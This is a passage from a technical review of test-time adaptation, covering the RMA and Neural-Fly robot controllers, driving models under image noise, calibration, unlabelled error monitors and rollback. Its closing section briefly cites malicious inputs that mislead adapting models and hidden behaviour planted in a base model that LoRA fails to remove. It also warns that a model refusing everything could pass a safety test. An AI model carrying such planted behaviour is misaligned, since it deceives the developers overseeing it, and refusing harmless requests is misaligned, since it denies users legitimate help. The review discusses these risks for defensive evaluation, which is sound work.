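3. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict z from the last half second of states and commands. The simulator supplies the true z as the target.
4. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate of z ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to issue 100 commands a second.

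No weights change in step 4. The estimate of z resembles the task vector that MMAML computes from a support set, except that the policy takes the estimate as an extra input. During step 3, the simulated robot walks using the module's estimates of z, including the poor early ones. If it used the true z instead, it would walk smoothly, and the module would not be trained on stumbles.

The table gives success rates in simulation. The test conditions ranged slightly more widely than in training, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

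| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RMA's policy given the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One robust policy, trained without z | 62.4% |
| Policy given estimates of the 17 conditions themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA's policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| z optimised on trial runs in the new conditions | 41.7% |

RMA came within three points of the policy that received the true z. Estimating the 17 conditions directly worked much worse. Different conditions can affect motion in the same way, so half a second of data may not be enough to distinguish them, but the policy only needs to choose the right action. RMA's 11-point lead over the robust policy is the fairest measure of what adaptation adds. Comparing RMA with and without its module is less fair, because its policy does worse without the module partly because it was trained to rely on z. The last row is weaker evidence about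 slower adaptation in general, because the conditions changed about once a second on average, too fast for a method that needs many trial runs.

With RMA, the real robot walked over sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 90% of runs across an oily plastic sheet, 80% across piles of cement and pebbles, and 70% down the steps of a hiking trail, although it had not trained on stairs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, twice the training maximum, with a high success rate. Causes of failure included sudden drops on the stairs and rocks that blocked several legs at once. The robot had no camera, so it could react to an obstacle only after touching it.

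Each indoor success rate comes from five trials, and four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. To protect the robot, Kumar and colleagues limited the real-world comparison to the manufacturer's controller and RMA's own policy without its adaptation module. They left out the robust policy, the strongest alternative in simulation, so the real trials probably overstate the benefit of adapting.

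### Neural-Fly

RMA infers a summary of its surroundings and feeds it to a fixed policy. Neural-Fly, the drone controller that O'Connell and colleagues built, instead updates 12 weights in flight. It models the force of the air on the drone as

f ≈ φ(x)a

where x contains the drone's velocity, tilt and motor commands, φ is a small network with four outputs, and a holds the weights that mix those outputs in each of the three directions. The features φ are the same in every wind, and only a depends on the wind.

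The training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six constant wind speeds between 0 and 6.1 m/s. Each round of meta-training uses data from one wind speed, solving for the best a on one batch and then training φ on a second batch from the same flight. The method has the same two loops as MAML, but it solves for a exactly instead of taking inner gradient steps. As in ANIL, only the last layer adapts.

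A drone leans into the wind, so φ could learn to infer the wind from the tilt, even though *a* is meant to account for the wind. φ would then predict the wrong force whenever the drone leaned for another reason. To discourage this, a second network learns to identify the wind from φ's outputs, and training penalises φ when that network succeeds.

In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force φâ from its command, where â is the current estimate of a. It updates the estimate 50 times a second, using a stepwise version of

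dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

The first term pulls the weights gently toward zero. The second corrects the difference between the predicted force and the measured force y. The third uses the tracking error s, which combines the errors in position and velocity. If the drone drifts east of its path, this term raises the estimate of the eastward push, and the controller pushes back harder. R reflects the noise in the measurements. The matrix P sets the size of each correction and follows its own equation:

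dP/dt = −2λP + Q − PφᵀR⁻¹φP

P grows at a rate set by Q, which reflects how quickly the wind is expected to change, and shrinks as measurements make the weights more certain. One update takes about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

### What the stability guarantee assumes

A controller and an estimator that each work well alone can become unstable together, because the estimate changes the flight and the flight changes the data behind the estimate. O'Connell and colleagues prove that this can't happen under their assumptions. The position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the highest value over time of

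C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

Here d is the part of the force that no mixture of the features can reproduce, ε is the measurement noise, da/dt is how fast the ideal weights change with the wind, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. Pulling the weights toward zero adds the term λ‖a‖, but it also means the proof doesn't require the flight path to exercise every feature.

The proof assumes that the drone follows the standard equations of motion, that it produces the force the controller commands, and that the planned path has no sudden jumps. It also assumes continuous updates, but the real system had delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds.

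Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits the error only in terms of d, and it doesn't ensure that d stays small in an unfamiliar wind. The paper proves a version for features that are always zero, so stability doesn't show that the features are useful, and flight tests are needed to show that. The table gives mean position errors in centimetres for a figure-of-eight course. INDI is an existing adaptive controller that estimates the air's force directly, without learned features.

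| Wind | No fast adaptation | INDI | Neural-Fly, no learned features | Neural-Fly, features from another drone | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s (outside training) | 14.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s (outside training) | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s | 28.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

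Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind, including one twice as strong as any in training. But its advantage over INDI shrank as the wind differed more from the training data. Its error was 37% lower at 4.2 m/s, 35% lower at 8.5 m/s and only 14% lower at 12.1 m/s. The drone flew through gates with about 10 cm to spare, but in winds of at most 4.9 m/s. At 12.1 m/s, its average error on the figure-of-eight would have used up most of that margin.

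### Known variations and broken parts

A broken part may be a kind of change that the training data never included, whereas a stronger wind or a heavier load is a larger amount of something the data already varied. RMA's training changed each motor's strength by up to 10%, so it didn't train the encoder to represent a dead motor or the policy to walk with one. For Neural-Fly, a broken rotor can violate an assumption of the proof, because the drone may no longer be able to produce the force that the controller commands.

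One response is to include faults in training. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a policy on a list of actuator failures. When one leg fails, the reward encourages the robot to shift its weight over the healthy ones. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) works similarly to RMA, but estimates a description of the robot's own body. Its tests included restricting one leg's joints to 30% of their normal range and adding a 5 kg load. In simulation, it performed nearly as well as a policy given the true description. These methods help only with the kinds of fault that someone thought to include in training.

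Another approach is to train one policy on many different bodies and give it a longer history. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a walking model trained this way, which adapted within seconds to two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that were absent from its training. When the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, a change the model hadn't been trained on, the robot began to walk on its knees after tens of seconds. RMA's module couldn't accumulate evidence over that long because it discards everything older than half a second. Tens of seconds of failed movements are tolerable for a robot on the ground but not for a drone in the air.

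Other researchers let the damaged robot search for a new gait. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a robot missing two legs could move about 30 cm after about 30 generations of candidate gaits, though it also turned by about 20 degrees. Kim (2026) points out in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* that trying gaits on the robot itself is also difficult because each attempt changes the robot's position, speed and contact with the ground, so the next attempt starts from a different state. Kim's method uses short trials and predicts which gait will keep working when the robot repeats it.

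With more time, developers can retrain the policy. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) collected about 30 minutes of real data per condition, updated a learned model of the robot's motion, and fine-tuned the walking policy inside that model. The original policy failed every trial with a 15 kg load and on oiled ground, while the retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oiled ground. However, Kumar and colleagues had warned that collecting even three to five minutes of data might be impractical.

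Large pretrained language models could in principle reason about a fault that nobody anticipated. The review *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025) cites a system in which a language model adapted a two-jointed arm to sudden changes by tuning its controller's parameters, and succeeded in every test. This is early evidence, because a two-jointed arm is much simpler than a walking robot. The review also warns that language models sometimes propose unstable actions when the prompt leaves out relevant information.

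### Driving with degraded cameras

Driving models that turn camera images directly into a planned path have many more parameters than RMA or Neural-Fly, and the shift usually affects what the car sees rather than how it moves. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adapt such models during a drive. They combine entropy minimisation, as in Tent, with a signal from the car's own motion:

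1. The model processes the previous moment's input again and predicts where the car should be now. The loss is the squared distance from the car's observed position, plus the entropy of the model's object detections.
2. One gradient step changes the scales and shifts in selected normalisation layers, on average about 0.01% of the parameters. (Fang and colleagues report 0.11%, but their own parameter counts give about a tenth of that.)
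3. The system keeps each changed parameter within 0.005 of its own recent running average.
4. It accepts the update only if the position error from step 1 has fallen. Otherwise, it restores the previous parameters.

An update takes 20 milliseconds on average and 47 for UniAD, the slowest of the six models timed. Unlike Neural-Fly, the method has no stability guarantee. The limit in step 3 shifts with the running average, so many small accepted updates can still move the parameters far from their original values.

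The main tests replayed recorded drives with heavy noise added to the images. For UniAD, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths was 0.94 m with clean images, 1.38 m with noise and 1.25 m with noise after adaptation. The share of plans that led to a collision was 0.29%, 0.95% and 0.72% in the same three cases. Without step 4, which rejects bad updates, the collision rate after adaptation was 0.96%, about the same as with no adaptation. Using the position signal without the entropy term raised the collision rate to 0.99%, although it brought the planned path closer to the recorded one.

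Averaged over six models, adaptation recovered 36.4% of the path accuracy lost to noise. That average includes one model that recovered 94.8%, but noise had increased its error by only about 2 cm. The other five averaged 24.7%. Adaptation also helped with a natural change in conditions, reducing path error by 5% to 15% when a model trained only in Boston drove in three districts of Singapore.

Recorded drives make the position signal more informative than it would be if the model were driving. The recorded car follows its original driver, not the model's plan, so its observed position serves as a slightly delayed correct answer. When the model steers, a car that accurately follows a bad plan still ends up where the plan predicted, so the position error stays small and the signal mainly shows failures to follow the plan.

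The fairest test therefore had the models drive a simulated car themselves. Fang and colleagues ran five models on ten routes each, with heavy image noise. The table shows the summed results.

| Result over 50 runs | Clean images | Noise, unadapted | Noise, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driving score (out of 100) | 71.0 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| Successful runs | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Runs with a collision | 18 | 33 | 28 |

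Adaptation raised every model's driving score, but it prevented only a third of the extra collisions the noise caused. Three of the five avoided collisions came from a single model. Where Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, so developers should expect smaller gains.

The method also depends on accurate position and heading data. In tests of UniAD on recorded drives with blurred images, adaptation recovered 57.5% of the lost path accuracy when typical errors were 1 m in satellite position and 2 degrees in heading. At 4 m and 10 degrees, it recovered none, because the position signal had become as unreliable as the images.

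## Detecting when an adaptation does harm

After deployment, a developer often has no labels for checking whether an adaptation helped. The model's average confidence can stand in for measured accuracy if the model is well calibrated, since a calibrated model that is 90% confident on average should be right about 90% of the time. But many adaptations change the confidence along with the answers. In the earlier example of three cats and a dog, minimising entropy raised average confidence from 88% to 97% while accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, so a developer judging by confidence would have concluded that the adaptation worked.

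### Calibration after adaptation

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's accuracy and confidence, weighted by the group's size nₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

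Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked this error while Tent adapted a classifier to small photographs with added noise. The error tripled from the start of the stream to the end, even though the kind of noise stayed the same. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) also reports that Tent becomes overconfident as it adapts.

Nam and colleagues then measured ECE separately for right and wrong predictions, and found that both errors rose with the severity of the corruption. Among right predictions, accuracy is 100%, so ECE is the amount by which confidence falls short of 100%. Among wrong ones, accuracy is zero, so ECE is the average confidence. The result therefore implies that as corruption becomes more severe, confidence falls for Tent's right answers and rises for its wrong ones. This is worse than general overconfidence, which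 a developer could correct by lowering every score, because it makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen in advance, which can't suit changing conditions. When Nam and colleagues ran images with 15 types of corruption, one type after another, through a model that didn't adapt, the first and last 1,000 images both had an expected calibration error of about 20%, but the pattern of errors across confidence levels was very different.

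Their alternative, style invariance, ignores the model's stated confidence. It treats the mean and spread of each feature map in an early layer as the image's style, and the pattern that remains after normalisation as its content:

1. The method makes 20 variants of the image's features by adding random noise to the means and spreads.
2. It finds the share of variants that the model assigns to the same class as the original. This is the initial confidence.
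3. It makes another set of variants that distort the content instead, and finds the share that still get the same class.
4. It multiplies the initial confidence by one minus that second share.

If the model predicts the original class for 18 of 20 style variants and 2 of 20 distorted ones, the confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. A collapsed model that labels everything a cat would give the same answer for all 40 variants, so the confidence would be 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

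The table gives the average ECE over 12 combinations of network and adaptation method. Dropout averages predictions made with random units switched off, and PseudoCal sets its temperature using blended images.

| Test | Temperature scaling | Dropout | PseudoCal | Style invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one corruption at a time | 21.9% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing corruptions | 18.3% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 7.1% |
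| CIFAR-100-C, one corruption at a time | 13.8% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing corruptions | 44.4% | 12.4% | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 17.4% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-C, changing corruptions | 15.4% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 8.4% |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 13 points, but that average includes a fourth alternative with errors of up to 48%. Compared with the best alternative in each row, the improvement is 2.5 to 8.3 points. Average confidence can also differ from accuracy by as much as the remaining calibration error (ECE), so with an ECE of 8%, the method could miss a five-point drop in accuracy.

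Calibration matters for adapted language models too. Trojan and Gebala (*HypeLoRA*, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa and found that neither was consistently better calibrated. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, LoRA's expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.6% and full fine-tuning's was 7.2%. On film reviews, full fine-tuning had the slightly lower error, 3.5% against 4.6%. Longer training worsened calibration in the LoRA and hypernetwork versions they tracked, even while task scores were still improving, so a developer who stops training at the highest accuracy may get an overconfident model.

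They also generated LoRA's matrices, A and B, with a hypernetwork. In one version, the hypernetwork produced both matrices. In another, it produced only B, and A stayed at its random starting values. The grammar score below is a correlation, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Adapter | Grammar score | Grammar ECE | Film review accuracy | Film review ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
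| Ordinary LoRA | 63.9 | 12.0% | 95.0% | 4.6% |
| Generated A and B | 64.4 | 11.9% | 94.8% | 4.0% |
| Generated B, fixed A | 60.7 | 10.0% | 94.6% | 2.8% |

Fixing A improved calibration but reduced accuracy. With a simpler hypernetwork, it made both worse. The hypernetwork's only input was a trained code for each weight matrix, so these results don't show how well calibrated an adapter would be if a hypernetwork generated it from a task description or a document. The tests also used data with no distribution shift.

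### Estimating the error rate without labels

A monitor can still use confidence scores if it doesn't take them at face value. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use them only to rank predictions from more to less doubtful, and they check the ranking again each time the model changes. For classification errors, the method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the developer sets aside 1,000 labelled examples from the original conditions and measures the base model's error rate on them.
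2. The monitor flags a prediction if its uncertainty (one minus the highest class probability) exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones on the labelled examples.
3. After every update, it runs the adapted model on the same labelled examples and chooses a new threshold. If Tent has made the model more confident about everything, the threshold falls accordingly.
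4. It counts the share of incoming predictions above the threshold, averages this over all batches so far, and subtracts the base model's rate of false flags from step 2. The result is a cautious estimate of the error rate.
5. It raises an alarm if a statistical lower limit on this estimate exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate by more than a set tolerance, which was five percentage points in most of the experiments.

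Step 4 relies on a simple identity:

error rate = flagged − flagged but right + unflagged but wrong

Only the first term can be computed without labels, so the monitor replaces the other two with the false-flag rate measured before deployment. This gives a valid lower limit as long as the false-flag rate in deployment is no higher than the pre-deployment rate plus the rate of missed errors.

Suppose the original false-flag rate was 5% and the monitor now flags 40% of predictions, so the estimated error rate is 40 − 5 = 35%. If 8% of predictions are now false flags and the monitor misses another 6% that are wrong, the true error rate is 40 − 8 + 6 = 38%, and 35% is a valid lower limit. If 12% are false flags and the monitor misses only 1%, the true rate is 40 − 12 + 1 = 29%, and the estimate is too high.

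Step 5 has to allow for repeated checking. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable to run once, but repeating it after every batch will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. The method therefore uses a confidence sequence, a set of limits wide enough to hold at all time steps simultaneously with a chosen probability. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%, however long the stream.

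This guarantee applies to any kind of shift and any adaptation method, provided that incoming examples are independent of each other and the condition on false flags holds. Consecutive video frames, for example, are not independent. Checking the condition on false flags requires labels from the deployment data, which the developer doesn't have. Schirmer and colleagues had labels for their experiments and found that the condition held in nearly all cases. The main exception was an unadapted model under heavy noise.

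In tests with Tent, SAR and two other adaptation methods, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every method on photographs with the heaviest noise. It also detected the rise in error on portraits from later years than the training data. It correctly raised no alarm on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. A simpler monitor that used average uncertainty as the error rate missed the rise on the portraits for every method.

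The monitor also detected a collapse to one class, which the researchers caused with a very high learning rate. A collapsed model misclassifies almost all the labelled examples from the original conditions too, so the threshold in step 3 moves to a value that flags nearly everything. A developer could detect the same collapse without the monitor by measuring the adapted model's accuracy on those examples.

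Harm that builds up slowly is harder to detect. For two methods that adapt only the final layer, the monitor missed a severe shift until the researchers replaced uncertainty with the distance from an image's features to the nearest class. The estimated error rate must also rise about 11 points above the original before an alarm is possible, because the paper's formula adds about six points with 1,000 labelled examples and the tolerance adds five. The paper reports that 100 examples worked nearly as well, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula, which would then add 19 points.

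A long period of good performance delays the alarm further, because the monitor averages over the whole stream. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 60%. Even if the monitor measured every error correctly, the average wouldn't exceed 25% until 143 batches later. The experiments with severe noise began with the shift already present, so they don't show this delay. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that delays could be too long where late detection is harmful.

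A few true labels can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses machine-generated labels for many examples and corrects the resulting error estimate with true labels for a few. Suppose the generated labels give an error rate of 12% overall, but on the examples with true labels they give 11% when the real rate is 18%. Adding that 7-point gap to the overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 19%. The paper reports faster and more accurate detection than earlier monitors that used only true labels or none.

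### Deciding whether to adapt

An alarm from Schirmer and colleagues' monitor means the model is doing worse than it did before deployment, but adapting it may still have helped. When they gradually increased the noise, the error rate passed the limit later with Tent than without it, so the adaptation was helping. Deciding whether to adapt requires comparing the adapted model with the unadapted one on the same data.

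Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, made this comparison for 15 corruptions at five severity levels. They tested recomputed statistics, Tent and EATA, the version of Tent with filters. All three raised average accuracy by 12 to 13 points, but each lowered it in six or seven of the 75 conditions. Most of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. There was little to correct, and the methods had replaced statistics from the full training set with noisier ones from 200 images. Always adapting is therefore a poor default for a system that spends most of its time in normal conditions.

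Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, decide separately for each batch, using a few labels. Their method, PORTAL, treats the unadapted model as one candidate among several. The others might recompute the normalisation statistics, average the predictions for an image and its mirror image, or do both. For each batch, PORTAL does the following:

1. It records every candidate's predictions before asking for any labels.
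2. It divides the batch into images it may ask someone to label and images that only need an answer.
3. It groups images by the candidates' predictions. For example, one group might contain every image that the unadapted model calls a dog and the adapted one calls a horse.
4. It requests a label from the group where the answer is most likely to change the choice of candidate. Each label updates the estimated accuracy of all the candidates at once.
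5. It stops when the remaining labels can't change the leader, or when the possible gain in accuracy is worth less than another label. The leading candidate then answers for the rest of the batch.

PORTAL uses labels only for images on which the candidates disagree, because the others can't affect the choice. The table compares PORTAL with always using new statistics and mirror images. In the first test, a network trained on photographs classified images from PACS, which also includes art, cartoons and sketches. The images arrived one class at a time.

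| Test | Unadapted | Always adapt | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, classes in blocks | 50.9% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.5% | 79.7% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 33.0% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

PORTAL avoided the failure on PACS but was only 0.4 points better than leaving the model alone. On the other two tests, it was about 0.4 points worse than always adapting. It is useful because users don't have to know beforehand whether adapting is better than leaving the model alone. It needed about 600 labels for the CIFAR-10-C tests and 400 for CIFAR-100-C, over 90% fewer than a method that chose images by how strongly the candidates disagreed.

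Old labels can also be misleading. In a simulated stream, Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed which classes were correct without changing the candidates' predictions. The version that weighted all past labels equally did not request more, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. When the weight of older labels was reduced by 10% at each step, accuracy fell only to 67.7%. This kind of change, called concept shift, can't be detected from the images alone, so a selector needs to request an occasional label even when its confidence is high.

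Developers can use labels to train a model as well as to choose between models. In another test on PACS, always using new statistics and mirror images gave 59.7% accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues also used the labels to train a new final layer, PORTAL reached 72.6%, with 393 labels per stream. A developer who can get a few hundred labels may therefore gain more by training on them than by using them only to check a method that adapts without labels.

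### Simpler safeguards

Keeping the unadapted model takes little storage when an adaptation changes only normalisation layers or an adapter, though running both models roughly doubles the computation. The images on which the two models disagree are worth labelling, but disagreement alone isn't a sign of harm, because a useful adaptation also has to change some answers.

**A small labelled check set** can reveal large failures but not small ones. Suppose an adaptation changes 10% of a model's answers, correcting 4% and spoiling 6%, so accuracy falls by two points. With 75 randomly chosen labels, the measured difference has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the loss would look like a gain nearly a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues similarly found, using real predictions, that 75 labels left a 24% to 39% chance of choosing the worse of two candidates. Cutting the standard deviation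 to one point would take about 1,000 random labels, but only about 100 if the developer labels just the images on which the original and adapted models disagree.

The check set should include examples from the original conditions, to detect forgetting and collapse, and from the new conditions, to test whether the adaptation works. Choosing examples for convenience is risky because the easiest images to label may favour the worse model, in which case labelling more of them would only increase confidence in the wrong choice.

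**Limits on update size** prevent one bad batch from doing much damage, but they can also stop the adaptation from working. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from that of recomputing statistics alone, so its gradient steps had almost no effect on accuracy. They attribute this to EATA's filter for uncertain predictions.

The more likely cause is a second filter, which skips an image if its prediction is too similar to the average of those already used. They set the similarity limit at 0.05. But with ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, to an average spread evenly over the classes, so the filter would reject nearly every image. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is 0.03, which is under the limit, so the image passes. Nam and colleagues list 0.05 as the setting for ImageNet-C, which has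 1,000 classes, and 0.4 for CIFAR-10-C. Copying a filter's limit from one dataset to another can therefore stop adaptation without any visible error.

**Rollback** restores earlier weights when a check fails. SAR and the driving method described earlier do this automatically, and CoTTA, another test-time method, resets a random selection of parameters to their original values at every step. Since an alarm can come long after the damage began, the most recent saved version may be faulty too. It is safer to keep several versions and return to the latest one that passes the labelled check. Rollback can't undo answers the model has already given or movements a robot has already made.

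A developer can also use an update for the current batch and then discard it. Zhang and colleagues ran two copies of a model on the same data, keeping each update in one copy and undoing it in the other. Keeping the update raised accuracy on the current batch by 0.23 points but lowered it on the next by 0.20. The differences are small, but they show why a good result on one batch isn't enough reason to keep an update.

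### Effects on safety behaviour

A language model learns to refuse dangerous requests during training, much as it learns its other abilities, so adapting it to a narrow task could weaken its refusals. Accuracy on the new task wouldn't reveal this, because a set of clinical questions or programming problems seldom includes requests the model should refuse.

The Brazilian clinical study is indirect evidence of the risk. Its LoRA adapter made the model worse at following instructions, although nothing in the guidelines it was trained on taught it to ignore instructions. That test didn't measure refusals, and a model can lose one trained behaviour and keep another, but the result shows that harmless training data can damage behaviour the developer wasn't trying to change.

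Adaptation can also allow deliberate harm. Schirmer and colleagues cite work on malicious inputs that mislead models as they adapt, and Luong and Chen (2026) report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that LoRA often fails to remove hidden behaviour planted in a base model.

Removing an adapter restores the base model's refusals, so rollback is easier than after full fine-tuning. The remedies for forgetting may also help during training, but they need data that show the behaviour they are meant to protect. General web text, for instance, contains few examples of a model declining a request, so mixing it in may do little to preserve refusals.

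Developers can test for the problem directly by giving the same requests to the model with and without the adapter. The test should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, like those that Alderete and colleagues' classifiers often flagged by mistake. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would pass. Testing one adapter isn't enough for a hypernetwork that generates a new adapter for each document or question, since the next one may behave differently.
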